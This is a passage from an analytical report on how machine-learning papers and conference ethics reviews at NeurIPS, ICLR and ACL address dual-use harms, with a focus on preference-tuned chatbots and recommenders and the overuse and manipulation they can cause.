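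Once the statement became optional, most authors stopped writing one. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) used a program to search the NeurIPS 2021 papers and their appendices for phrases such as "societal impact" and "negative impact". It found a discussion in 768 papers, or 32.9%. To check for misses, they read a dozen of the other papers and found no discussion in them. This was a small check. If one in five of the other papers had contained a discussion, a random dozen would still have included none about 7% of the time. Even with that many missed, fewer than half of the papers would have discussed social impact, compared with about 90% the year before.

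More recent figures come from EMNLP, a large conference on language processing that published the checklists of its accepted papers in 2025. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 checklists and found that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks or social impacts of their work.

The 53% is a share of the 1,809 papers in the main track only. The other 1,405 papers appeared in Findings, a companion track for work that reviewers consider narrower or less thoroughly tested, and the pattern there was similar. The 53% also seems to combine "no" and "not applicable" answers. Jinnath and Zhao count 223 "no" answers to the risk question in the main track, or about 12% of the papers, which would leave about 41% with "not applicable".

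They go on to describe the authors who answered "no" as claiming that their work carries no risks, but the question asks only whether the authors *discussed* any risks. One author might answer "no" because the work seems harmless, and another because the risks are real but the paper was already too long. "Not applicable" is closer to a claim of no risk, but the published guidance explains only what "yes" and "no" require. "Not applicable" is also the quickest answer, because it needs no justification. It is safest to conclude only that a little over half of the main-track papers did not report a discussion of risks, since we don't know what their authors believed about the risks.

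The remaining 47% probably overstates how many papers discuss harm to people. Some authors who answered "yes" pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical problems. Many authors also seem to have filled in the form carelessly. Jinnath and Zhao found at least one contradiction in 281 of the main-track checklists, such as an author reporting that they had created no datasets or models and then reporting that they had documented them. About one in six of the "no" answers on risk lacked the reason that the rules ask for.

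### Which harms do authors name?

Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the 2020 statements, chosen at random, and built a list of themes as they read.

| Theme | Share of the 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and work | 6% |
| Media, including deepfakes and misinformation | 6% |
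| Making technology available to more people | 6% |

Not all of these are harms. Most authors who mentioned efficiency presented it as a benefit, and some who mentioned privacy had found a way to protect it. Nanayakkara and colleagues did not count how many statements mentioned misuse, but they noticed a common format in which authors describe several benefits and end with a short caveat. One group ended by observing that any reinforcement learning method could have military uses, including theirs. This is true, but it also applies to thousands of other papers, so a reader learns nothing specific about this one.

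A statement from a paper on image generation shows that authors could do better. The authors hoped that making their generator easier to control would help a wider range of people create content, but they also pointed out that easier access would lower the technical barrier to making harmful deepfakes. This would reach step 4 on the five-step scale because it traces the harm to the paper's own contribution. It was also unusual, since nearly all of the 17 statements about making technology more widely available treated wider access as good news.

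Other authors argued that their work only improved an existing capability, so it was unlikely to help anyone who could already misuse it. But small improvements accumulate, as they have with DPO variants.

Authors also tended to emphasize positive impacts. In the full set of 2020 statements, Ashurst and colleagues found an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative". This crude measure may well make the statements look more balanced than they were, because "we foresee no negative consequences" also contains a negative word. In 2021 NeurIPS explicitly directed authors towards negative impacts. When Liu and colleagues read a random 231 of that year's statements, 36% still discussed positive impacts, and some discussed only those.

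Authors mentioned malicious users in 33 of the 231 statements (14%), repeating the same few examples, mainly deepfakes, fake news and surveillance. In another 18 statements (8%), they said that their work was theoretical and so had no impact on society. Some authors acknowledged a problem but attributed it to their whole subfield. For example, a paper on clustering conceded that clustering methods in general can be unfair or invade privacy, but its authors said they expected it to add nothing to what was already known.

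NLP researchers wrote about misuse fairly often. Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*, searched 8,048 articles from 2022 and 2023 for headings such as "Ethics Statement" and extracted 1,580 statements. Most contained disclaimers, typically that the authors had no ethical concerns, had paid their annotators fairly, or followed the ACL's code of ethics. More than a third of the papers identified no ethical issue. The most frequent concerns in the rest were bias, misuse, privacy, misinformation, toxicity and environmental impact. Because the study reduced each concern to a keyword, "misuse" could stand for a careful paragraph about political advertising or for one sentence saying that someone might misuse the work.

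Karamolegkou and colleagues also surveyed 200 people about their ethical concerns over language technology. Laypeople raised several that the researchers had not found in the statements, including isolation, over-dependence on AI, and the loss of human creativity. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the survey asked about the technology as a whole, whereas someone writing a paper on machine translation had no particular reason to mention isolation. The respondents also don't represent the public, since most were between 20 and 40 and the survey reached them online.

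Isolation and over-dependence are harms one would expect from a companion chatbot that succeeds too well at its intended objective. The usual list of bias, misuse and privacy has no obvious place for them, so a team that tuned a chatbot for longer conversations could work through the list carefully and still miss the most likely problem.

### How many do anything about the harm?

Liu and colleagues found that 26 of the 231 NeurIPS statements from 2021 (11%) proposed a mitigation and 5 (2.2%) described one that the authors had carried out. Some proposals were specific. For example, authors who planned to work with hospitals listed several technical settings that would make it harder to attack patients' privacy. Others said only that someone should make sure the method wasn't used for harm. One mitigation that had been carried out was an efficient algorithm, proposed in the paper itself, to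 reduce the environmental impact of training large models. This counts as a mitigation, but the authors may well have wanted the algorithm anyway.

One of the proposals was to use preference tuning because trained agents might not act as people wanted. Human preference data would be collected and used to fine-tune and filter the agents before deployment. This was sensible in 2021 and still is. It also shows how an impact statement could present preference data as a safeguard, which is an awkward starting point for anyone who later has to ask whether their own preference data might do harm.

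These percentages cover only papers with a statement, and two thirds of the papers at NeurIPS 2021 apparently had none. If the 231 statements are typical, and authors who wrote no statement did not discuss harm elsewhere, then about 5% of all papers mentioned malicious users and fewer than 1% carried out any mitigation.

Research on AI systems that break into computers can help show whether the subject matter explains this, because it has a very obvious route to harm, unlike a lot of machine learning research. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examines 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that present language-model agents for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. A criminal could use the same agents to attack a system without its owner's consent.

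Happe and Cito scored every paper on eleven aspects of ethics reporting. One of them coded the papers, two language models coded them again as a check, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement. They found that 31 of the papers (57%) recognised that someone could abuse the agent, and 19 of these gave a concrete example or described the impact. Only 8 papers (15%) took a concrete countermeasure, which meant reporting a vulnerability or a bypassed safeguard to whoever could fix it, restricting access to their code for security reasons, or giving defenders advice specific to language models. Including generic advice, such as telling people to secure their systems, raises the number to 17, just under a third.

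| Sample | Mention misuse | Carry out a concrete step |
|---|---|---|
| 231 statements from NeurIPS 2021, coded by Liu and colleagues | 14% | 2.2% |
| All papers at NeurIPS 2021, if those statements are typical | about 5% | under 1% |
| 54 papers on offensive agents, coded by Happe and Cito | 57% | 15% |

The columns are not exactly comparable, because the NeurIPS rows count a step against any harm. In both fields, though, far more papers mention harm than act against it. Of the 31 papers on offensive agents that recognised the danger, 24 reported no concrete countermeasure.

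In 91% of the papers, the researchers described precautions for their own experiments, such as running the agent in an isolated environment or having a person approve its commands. These precautions protect the laboratory but not the public once the code is released. Half of the papers released code or attack prompts, and 70% of those mentioned misuse, compared with 44% of the rest. Perhaps deciding to release something makes people think about who will use it, or perhaps authors who write more about everything also release more.

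Happe and Cito also made a much more generous count, in which they treated every unreleased program as a deliberate precaution, accepted generic advice, and assumed that anyone who protected their own laboratory had understood the danger. By this count, authors recognised the problem in 96% of the papers and did something about it in 70%. The true figures are presumably somewhere between the two counts, since some authors withhold code for good reasons they never write down.

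The 43% who did not mention misuse are hard to interpret, because some may have thought it too obvious to write. Security researchers, for example, already know that an automated attacker could be used to attack people. That explanation would not work for a recommender or a polite chatbot, where the harm is less obvious and readers are less likely to think of it themselves.

### What follows for preference-tuning papers

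None of these studies separates preference-tuning papers from the rest. The NeurIPS statements predate DPO, and very few of the ACL statements from 2022 and 2023 can come from papers that used it. EMNLP 2025 must have included many such papers, but the 53% figure covers papers on all topics, from chatbots to the grammar of rare languages.

The samples also leave out many of the venues where applied papers appear. Much of the research on recommenders goes to RecSys, SIGIR (information retrieval) or KDD (data mining), and much of the research on images goes to CVPR. These conferences have different rules and reviewers, and we can't tell from these figures whether authors there write more or less about harm than authors at NeurIPS.

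There are two reasons to expect applied preference-tuning papers to do better than the NeurIPS average. Application papers almost never opted out in 2020, and people have heard much more about the misuse of language models since then. But the language of alignment and helpfulness can make the work sound safe already, and the usual list of harms often leaves out the kinds relevant to these papers.

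My guess is that about half of these papers mention some risk, since roughly half did at EMNLP 2025. Far fewer probably trace a harm to the preferences they trained on. Perhaps one in ten, and probably fewer, do something about it, given that only 15% did in a field that builds tools that automate break-ins. The ordering is more reliable than the numbers, because mentions were several times more common than action in every study that measured both.

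### The study nobody has done

No published study seems to have measured how often applied preference-tuning papers discuss dual use. Jinnath and Zhao have released data that would allow a rough measurement, including paper titles, checklist answers and links to the sections that authors cited. Two people might need a few weeks to pick out the papers that train on preferences, compare their answers on risk with everyone else's, and read the cited sections to see what the "yes" answers refer to. This would cover only one conference on language and leave out almost all work on recommenders and cameras.

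A proper study would collect papers from 2023 onwards from the general machine learning conferences and the specialised ones for recommendation, vision and language. Searching for "DPO" or "reward model" would return many papers that cite these methods without using them, so somebody would have to check that each paper trains on preferences. The study would then exclude safety research. The "Use-Inspired" category at NeurIPS might help identify applied papers there, but NeurIPS expects most submissions to go under "General", presumably including many applied ones.

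The coders should read each paper twice. On the first reading, they would see only the method and experiments, with any impact statement removed, and would list the harms that a reasonably careful person could foresee. On the second, they would search the whole paper, including appendices, for what the authors wrote about harm and rate it on something like the five-step scale. Without the first reading, they couldn't distinguish a team that overlooked a serious harm from one that had little to report. Happe and Cito deal with part of this problem by marking some of their categories "not applicable", for example when an agent found no new vulnerability that its authors could have disclosed. The coders should also record which kind of harm the authors discuss and what they release, because a paragraph about privacy doesn't address the harm of publishing a reward model that has learned how to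 keep people talking.

Two people should code each paper independently and report how often they agree. Language models could help code large numbers of papers, but their output would need checking against human judgements. In an experiment at NeurIPS 2024, Goldberg and colleagues let authors use GPT-4 to review their own checklist answers before submitting. Most found it useful, but 20 of the 52 who described problems said it was inaccurate, and 14 said it was too strict. The researchers could also get better scores from it by inventing justifications. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, but a model that rates well-written boilerplate highly would be a poor judge of impact statements.

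The comparison group matters as much as the coding. Suppose only 15% of papers on preference-tuned recommenders included a discussion of overuse. That low rate might reflect something about preference tuning, or about people who build recommenders in general. To tell the difference, each paper needs to be matched with one from the same conference and year that tackles a similar task without preference tuning. A second comparison, with preference-tuning papers presented as safety research, would show whether authors notice more when safety is the stated subject.

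About 300 papers would be enough to estimate a share of 15% to within four percentage points. Comparing two groups would take more, about 250 papers in each for the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 15% and 25%. Reviewers for a single large conference read more than that every year.

Even then, the study would measure what authors write rather than what they notice. Some will have discussed a harm and left it out because no reviewer would notice the omission. Others will have copied a sentence about misuse from their last paper without thinking about the current one. The coders could find out how common both are by writing to a sample of authors, describing a harm from the first reading, and asking whether it came up during the work. People misremember such things in their own favour, so it would help to ask before telling them what their paper says.

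## Does ethics review catch what authors leave out?

If authors leave a harm out of their paper, a reviewer can still raise it. NeurIPS has run a separate ethics review since 2020, and ICLR and the ACL conferences have similar arrangements. These reviews catch some dual-use problems but probably miss more. When they do catch one, the usual result is an extra paragraph in the paper.

### From a flag to a decision

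Suppose the team that tuned the subscription chatbot to keep more customers submits its paper and answers "not applicable" to the checklist question on harm. At NeurIPS, the paper first goes to ordinary reviewers, who judge its technical merit. Any of them can tick a box to flag it for ethics review, and so can the area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews of a group of papers. According to *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021), the organisers that year assigned two ethics reviewers to each flagged paper. Many of the ethics reviewers came from outside machine learning. The authors could respond to their comments, and the area chair weighed everything before deciding.

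The procedure is much the same today. In its latest call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) explains that ethics reviewers point out risks and recommend mitigations, and that only the main committee accepts or rejects papers. The committee may reject a paper that grossly violates the conference's code of ethics, but this rarely happens.

Ethics review could miss a concern about the chatbot at several points. A reviewer checking the training method may never think about customers trying to cancel. A reviewer who does has to choose from a list of areas, and the closest is "inappropriate potential applications and impact", with human rights concerns as its example. That reviewer could reasonably decide that an annoying chatbot doesn't violate anyone's human rights and leave the box empty.

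Ethics reviewers may not learn why a paper was flagged. The NeurIPS form in 2022 had no space for an explanation, and *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) counts more than 112 main-track papers flagged without a reason. By contrast, ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* require a justification with every flag. NeurIPS ethics reviewers in 2021 also didn't have to read the whole paper, and the section references in authors' checklists didn't give them enough information to judge it. An ethics reviewer could ask sensible questions about whether customers consented to the use of their chat logs without reading the page that explains which answers the team preferred.

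Ethics reviews also arrive late, after authors have seen their technical scores. Liu and colleagues add that nobody checks before acceptance whether authors have followed an ethics reviewer's advice, unless the area chair has made acceptance conditional on it.

### Flags and outcomes by year

In the 2020 pilot, ethics advisers saw only flagged papers with strong technical reviews. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) report in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that the organisers forwarded 13 papers, of which they rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their impact statements or removed problematic datasets. According to Liu and colleagues, NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds that year, so ethics may not have been the only reason for the four rejections.

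From 2021, flagged papers went to ethics reviewers whether or not they were likely to be accepted, so the later figures aren't comparable with the 13. The figures for 2021 come from Bengio and colleagues, those for 2022 and 2023 from NeurIPS (2023), and those for 2024 from the NeurIPS (2024) fact sheet.

| Year | Papers flagged | Share of submissions | Published outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 265 | 2.9% | 1 rejection on ethical grounds, 8 conditional acceptances |
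| 2022 | 474 | 4.37% | 4 recommendations to reject or accept conditionally (datasets track only) |
| 2023 | 502 | 3.77% | None |
| 2024 | 958 | 5.48% | None |
| 2025 | Not published | | None |
| 2026 | Not published so far | | None |

The 2021 row covers the main track. NeurIPS added its datasets track to ethics review late that year, and reviewers there flagged another 10 papers. The organisers rejected one of these partly on ethical grounds. All eight papers conditionally accepted to the main track were published.

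The two official counts of papers flagged in the 2022 NeurIPS ethics review differ. Luccioni and colleagues, who chaired the review, counted 500, with 419 in the main track and 81 in the datasets track. A year later, NeurIPS put the 2022 total at 474, with 362 in the main track and 112 in the datasets track.

The NeurIPS (2025) fact sheet lists 641 ethics reviewers and 21,575 submissions, but not the number of ethics flags. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) gives no ethics figures.

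The share of flagged papers rose by almost half between 2023 and 2024. Reviewers flag dataset papers more often, and there were more of them in 2024, but at 2023 flagging rates that increase would have raised the overall share only to about 4.0%. Either reviewers flagged papers more readily or the papers had more problems, and outsiders can't tell which without published outcomes.

### What the flags are about

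Most flags are not about dual use. The figures below are for the NeurIPS main track. A paper can have flags in several areas, and in 2022 some flags had no area listed.

| Area | 2021 (265 papers) | 2022 (362 papers) | 2023 (395 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful applications and impact | 52 (20%) | 47 (13%) | 76 (19%) |
| Privacy and security, including consent | 51 (19%) | 63 (17%) | 91 (23%) |
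| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 34 (13%) | 47 (13%) | 122 (31%) |
| Research integrity, including plagiarism | 47 (18%) | 56 (15%) | 63 (16%) |
| Responsible research practice | 30 (11%) | 30 (8%) | 61 (15%) |
| Poor evaluation of data and algorithms | 22 (8%) | 35 (10%) | 83 (21%) |
| Legal compliance | 28 (11%) | 17 (5%) | 39 (10%) |

NeurIPS gives the 2023 share for harmful applications as 21.0%, but it seems to have divided by the 2022 total. The correct share is 19.2%, which amounts to about one in 160 of all main-track submissions. Some privacy flags presumably concern surveillance, which is also a dual-use problem, so the true number is a little higher, but it is still small for a conference where many papers improve generative models.

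### False alarms and missed papers

A flag shows only that one person suspected a problem, and ethics reviewers often find no ethical issue. In 2021, 202 papers received two ethics reviews. For about 35% of them, both ethics reviewers ticked a box saying there was no ethical issue. For another 26%, only one did, and for the remaining 39%, neither did. Some reviewers had flagged papers simply because they thought the results were badly presented.

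For 2022, we know only the minimum number of false alarms in the main track. The chairs checked the 115 papers whose flags named no area of concern and found no apparent issue in 103 of them, about a quarter of all the main-track flags they counted. They don't report how many of the other 304 were false alarms. In the datasets track, 31 of the 81 flagged papers had a confirmed problem. The chairs considered two of these problems minor, 25 serious and four severe.

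Screening flagged papers before full review can save ethics reviewers a lot of time. In ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), the chairs sent only 75 of 391 flagged papers for full review. Some authors withdrew, and the reviewers found no issue in one paper, minor issues in 24 and major issues in 27, and recommended rejecting four. Authors submitted seven of the papers with major issues to the ACL conference, which accepted three after hearing from them. The main topics were how researchers built text collections, attacks on language models, and the use of language models in sensitive fields such as health and law, and did not include manipulation.

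Missed papers are harder to count, but an experiment at NeurIPS 2021 gives some idea. The organisers sent 882 papers to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that one committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but both flagged only three of the same papers. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the flagging was not purely random. But when one committee flagged a paper, the other also flagged it only about 13% of the time.

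Part of that disagreement comes from false alarms, which the second committee was right to ignore. But even if a third of the flags were mistaken and all three shared flags were sound, the chance that a second committee would catch a problem the first had caught would be only about one in five. This estimate is rough because it rests on three shared papers, but it would have to be far too low for ethics review to look reliable.

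The organisers know about this problem. In 2021 and 2022 they searched submissions for words linked to past trouble, such as "surveillance" and "facial recognition", and found papers that reviewers should have flagged. Such searches work for harms with a well-known vocabulary, but the paper on the subscription chatbot would use words such as "retention" and "satisfaction", and a search for those would return many harmless papers.

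### What ethics reviewers ask for

Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021, which covered 50 papers. In 22% of the reviews, the reviewers pointed out missing documentation or a missing discussion of harm, and in 70% they raised issues that needed more judgement, such as racial bias or surveillance.

Some of these concerns were specific. One paper showed how to identify individuals from a few of their decisions, and an ethics reviewer warned that marketers and the police would want this. The warning would have reached step 4 of the five-step scale if the authors had written it. It is also relevant to preference tuning, which depends on records of what people choose.

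Ethics reviewers usually made modest requests. In 51% of the reviews, they asked the authors to identify or discuss an issue, and in 27.1% they recommended mitigation, which sometimes meant only writing more about possible safeguards. They asked for material to be added in two thirds of the reviews and removed in 6%, such as experiments that predicted how attractive people are. One reviewer told the authors that they didn't have to "fix" the concerns, only explain how these affected the value of their model.

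Whenever authors replied, they accepted at least some of the advice. Many also defended themselves. In 27% of the replies they mentioned benefits of the work, and in 21% they narrowed its intended use. One team, for example, wrote that it actively did not want anyone to use its model in a product. Narrowing the intended use helps only if people who download the model read the paper and do what it says.

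These exchanges are not typical of the whole process, because the ethics reviews of 215 rejected papers never became public. Liu and colleagues found replies to 56 of the 96 public reviews (58%), but Bengio and colleagues found replies to only 31% of all 452 ethics reviews. The two figures may not be exactly comparable, because Liu and colleagues counted a shared reply once for each review it answered, but the gap is large. Authors whose papers were heading for rejection probably saw little point in arguing about ethics. The public sample makes authors look more cooperative than they were.

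The missing papers may also make the problems look milder, since the one paper that NeurIPS rejected on ethical grounds could be among them. This effect is probably small, because nearly all of the missing papers failed for other reasons. A new study would be harder under the current rules, because NeurIPS no longer labels flagged papers publicly and lets authors decide whether to make the ethics reviews of their accepted papers public.

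### An exchange about surveillance

Liu and colleagues' sample predates DPO, and no one seems to have published an account of an ethics review of an applied preference-tuning paper. The best place to look for such a review would be ICLR, which publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. Searching its submissions flagged for ethics review for "preference optimization" would take an afternoon, not counting the time to read the results.

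The closest example so far is an exchange over an applied NeurIPS 2021 paper whose method apparently recovers speech from video of a speaker. An ethics reviewer worried about surveillance and asked for recommendations on how researchers could work responsibly in this area, including which datasets to use and how to share models. In reply to an ethics review of the paper, the authors listed positive uses, including video calls in crowded places, long-distance conversation, and communication with people who cannot speak.

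Understanding someone far away is a real benefit, but it is also what an eavesdropper wants. The paper's list of benefits included the capability that worried the reviewer, and calling it "conversation" doesn't restrict it to people who have agreed to talk. A preference-tuning paper could answer a reviewer in the same way, by describing a more persuasive chatbot as one that helps people make better decisions.

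### When the whole subfield shares the harm

In 14 of the 96 reviews, the ethics reviewer described the problem as part of a larger one in the subfield or in machine learning generally. Some used this to excuse the paper. One wrote that the risk of misuse did not seem "particularly unique" to that type of image generator and should not prevent acceptance. Another thought that no single team should be held responsible for using two established but questionable datasets.

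Other ethics reviewers concluded the opposite. One pointed out that a paper that advances the state of the art in image generation also inherits the ethical issues of image generation. Another, reviewing work on training models across several hospitals' data, agreed that the privacy problems belonged to the general approach but still asked the authors to discuss the implications for health records.

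The excuse is a fairly good argument against rejection. Ethics reviewers see only a few of the papers that share a given harm, and which ones depends heavily on which committee reads them. Rejecting one paper for a harm it shares with 50 others would be unfair and would hardly reduce that harm.

A small contribution to an existing problem is a much weaker reason for saying nothing. Suppose ten papers each make it 20% cheaper to train a chatbot that talks customers out of leaving. Every team can truthfully write that its contribution is small and that the problem is not new. After the tenth paper the cost has fallen by 89%, and if all ten teams relied on that excuse, none of them has discussed the problem. Almost every team can also find a version of the excuse that fits. Teams that publish early on a method can say that nobody knows yet how people will use it, and later teams can say that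 the risks are already well known.

Asking for a citation is a simple way to test the excuse. If an earlier paper has discussed the harm properly, the authors can cite it and add a sentence on what their own work changes, such as the cost or skill required. If they can't find such a paper, the subfield hasn't dealt with the harm either, and the fact that it is common knowledge doesn't help a reader. Liu and colleagues similarly recommend that authors state which harms are specific to their paper and which are general, beginning with the specific ones.

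A single team can also sometimes do something about a shared problem. One paper in the sample used 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. When an ethics reviewer objected, the authors explained that they had used the dataset only because an earlier paper had, and agreed to replace it. The earlier paper had made the dataset look acceptable to them, and keeping it could have made it look acceptable to the next team.

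### What happens after a rejection

Most papers flagged for ethics at ICLR are not accepted, but many later appear elsewhere. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 2,498 ICLR submissions with an ethics flag, rising from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of these, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn, and the researchers matched 446 of those with a later public version. They then compared the two versions of each paper for changes related to the flag.

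| Change related to the flag | Papers |
|---|---|
| None visible | 217 (49%) |
| Mainly in the wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 (34%) |
| In the methods, the procedures or both | 76 (17%) |

Authors who changed the research itself added safety evaluations, obtained consent, removed identifying details or restricted access to data. Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 cases. In these, authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version.

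Some of the 83% who changed nothing or only the wording may have been right, because the correct response to a mistaken flag is to do nothing, and Nishi and colleagues don't separate mistaken flags from sound ones. If a third of the flags were mistaken, as at NeurIPS in 2021, and all 76 changes answered sound ones, about a quarter of the sound flags led to a change in the research. That is higher than the 17% for all flags, but still low. The study also leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, which would count as a strong effect, and it can't show that flags caused the changes it found.

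Nishi and colleagues invited 25 researchers to interviews, but only three took part. One said that reviews mostly filter papers. Another compared the process to a coin flip and had rewritten the abstract and introduction while leaving the methods essentially unchanged. They may not speak for many others, but their attitude makes sense given how much the outcome depends on who reviews the paper. If a second committee probably won't raise the same concern, resubmitting is much easier than collecting new data.

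Nishi and colleagues suggest requiring authors to disclose earlier flags, in confidence, when they resubmit. The new conference could then ask an independent ethics reviewer to look at the concern without telling the ordinary reviewers. This would stop a concern from disappearing because a paper is resubmitted elsewhere. It would also carry false alarms from one conference to the next, so authors would need a way to dispute them. The proposal lets authors say that they disagree.

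### Stanford's review before funding

All of these reviews take place after the team has finished most of the work. By then, a preference-tuning team has already decided which outputs to prefer, collected the pairs and trained the model. Objecting to the preferences means asking the team to start again, so it's not surprising that most ethics reviewers ask for an added paragraph instead.

Stanford University tried reviewing projects earlier, before they received funding. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the university's Ethics and Society Review, which they designed and ran, in *ESR*. Researchers applying for certain AI grants have to submit a short statement with their proposal. In it, they identify the main risks to society, set out principles for reducing them, and explain how the research design follows those principles. Faculty from fields such as philosophy, medicine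 and computer science read the statements for proposals the funder wants to support. They can ask for changes or suggest collaborators, and the researchers get no money until the process is complete. The funder still makes the final decision.

Ethics review of papers covers the possible long-range effects of applying research, which ordinary university ethics boards leave out. Those boards protect people who take part in experiments, and under US regulations they should not consider such effects.

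Bernstein and colleagues illustrate the statement with a reinforcement learning system meant to keep students enrolled. The system might learn to concentrate on the students easiest to retain and neglect those most at risk. The researchers could plan for this by bringing in someone who studies education in marginalised communities and by testing the system on different groups. Authors tend to miss this kind of harm, which comes from the intended objective, when they list harms.

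The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It went back to the researchers at least once on all of the large grants and on 29% of the small ones. Dual use was among the most common issues it raised, along with harm to minority groups, the choice of people to consult, and unrepresentative data. In a survey afterwards, 58% of researchers said the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

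This 58% and the 17% from ICLR measure different things. The Stanford figure is based on researchers' accounts of their own projects, in a study by the people who created the review process, while the ICLR figure comes from comparing papers. A researcher might honestly report an influence that no reader could find in the finished work, and nobody compared the funded projects with similar ones that had skipped the review. Still, the panel could ask for changes while they were easy to make, which conference reviewers almost never can.

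Early review also has gaps. When a team applies for a grant, it may not know whether it will release a reward model, and that decision can matter more than anything in the proposal. Many preference-tuning projects never go through a grant panel, because a student can run DPO on an existing dataset in a few days and companies fund their own research. For those projects, conference reviewers are often the first people outside the team to ask about harm.

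## Do recommendation papers consider manipulation and overuse?

A recommender decides what to show someone next, such as a video, a book or a song. If it works well, the most likely harms are overuse and manipulation. Overuse is when people spend more time or money than they would like. Manipulation is when the system succeeds by exploiting weaknesses in people's judgement or by changing what they want. Three recent papers on preference tuning for recommenders discuss neither, although two discuss other harms.

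Three papers can illustrate how authors overlook a harm, but are too few to establish how common this is. Whether the omission matters depends partly on how realistic the harms are, and most of the evidence on that comes from chatbots trained on similar feedback.

### How a click becomes a preference

Developers can use a language model as a recommender by listing what a user has read or watched in the prompt and asking for the next item. They usually begin by fine-tuning the model on people's past choices. In preference tuning, the preferred output is an item that the user clicked or rated highly. The "rejected" outputs are often items picked at random from those the user never interacted with and may never have seen.

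Ordinary DPO uses only one rejected output at a time. This wastes a lot of data, because a catalogue contains thousands of items that the user didn't click. A variant called S-DPO compares the preferred item with several rejected ones at once. If $\rho(y)$ is again the log-probability ratio, which is positive when training has made an output more likely, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\beta\rho(y_w)}}{e^{\beta\rho(y_w)} + \sum_{l} e^{\beta\rho(y_l)}}$$

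The fraction is the preferred item's share of the total across all items. With a single rejected item, the formula becomes the DPO loss. Adding more rejected items doesn't always help, because most random items are easy to tell apart from the preferred one, and in some methods these easy comparisons outweigh the few informative ones.

Suppose a video site offers a user four videos late in the evening: a clip about a celebrity feud, a guitar lesson, a documentary and a recipe. The user clicks the feud clip, watches six more like it, and goes to bed an hour late. The next day, they wish they had picked the guitar lesson.

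If the site trains on the click, the feud is the preferred output and the other three videos are rejected. Say that training raises $\rho$ to +2 for the feud and lowers it to −1 for the others, with $\beta = 1$. The same model then gets very different results depending on the label:

| Source of the label | Preferred video | Its share of the total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The click | Celebrity feud | 87% | 0.14 |
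| The user's judgement the next day | Guitar lesson | 4% | 3.14 |

Before training, every video had a share of 25% and a loss of 1.39. Training has greatly improved the model as measured by clicks, but made it much worse by the user's own judgement. The usual offline test would not reveal the decline, because it measures how well the model predicts what people later chose, and this user did choose the feud.

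### Three papers and their impact statements

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, wanted to train on more rejected items without using much more computing. Their method shares rejected items among users with similar histories, so sampling three items per user can have the same effect as sampling 33.

*Mult-DPO* (Zhu, Steck and colleagues, 2026) deals with users who like several items. Every liked item should rank above every rejected one, but the data doesn't rank the liked items against each other. An exact calculation would have to consider every possible order of the liked items, and ten items can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways. Zhu and colleagues use a simpler loss and prove that it is never smaller than the exact one, so lowering it also lowers an upper limit on the exact loss.

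*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) takes its preference pairs from questionnaires. Most of the researchers work at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company.

| Paper | Preferred output | Deployed? | Measured gain | Step on the five-step scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | The item the user chose next | No deployment reported | First choice correct in 70–82% of cases, against 65–67% for S-DPO | 4 |
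| Zhu and colleagues | Several items, such as all films the user gave five stars | No deployment reported | Ranking score for the top five items 3–19% higher than the best rival DPO method, with a 3-billion-parameter model | 2 |
| Li and colleagues | A video the user called satisfying | Yes, on a short-video platform | "Satisfied" answers up 0.5–0.9%, "dissatisfied" answers down 0.7–1.1% | 1 |

In an appendix on broader impact, Ding and colleagues name two harms. They write that their method raises privacy concerns because it processes large amounts of user data, and that its mechanism for weighting rejected items could reinforce existing biases if it penalises some kinds of content or behaviour too heavily. They trace the second harm to a specific part of the method, so that warning reaches step 4, which few of the conference statements described earlier did. They did not carry out any mitigation.

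But they list more accurate and personalised recommendations only as a benefit, saying they would improve satisfaction and spare people irrelevant content. This assumes that people want whatever they choose. The method uses an older, simpler recommender to estimate how likely the user is to enjoy the rejected items, and training requires a wider gap between the preferred and rejected items when the rejected ones look like a poor match. This is a sensible precaution against treating a good song as a bad one just because the user never came across it. The method has no similar precaution for the preferred item, so the celebrity feud would count as fully preferred. Ding and colleagues could have applied the same idea there, for instance by giving less weight to a click if the user soon left or later gave the item a low rating.

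Zhu and colleagues write more generally that a model trained by their method, like one trained by any preference-based method, inherits the preferences in its training data. They recommend bias audits and human review before consumers use it, but didn't carry out an audit themselves. Their warning is roughly step 2, though a reader who counts "bias" as a named harm could put it at step 3. In the same appendix, they propose using the method for search, question answering and code generation, without discussing harm in those areas. Someone already worried about regretted clicks could read the sentence about inherited preferences as covering them, but other readers wouldn't think of regretted clicks from reading it.

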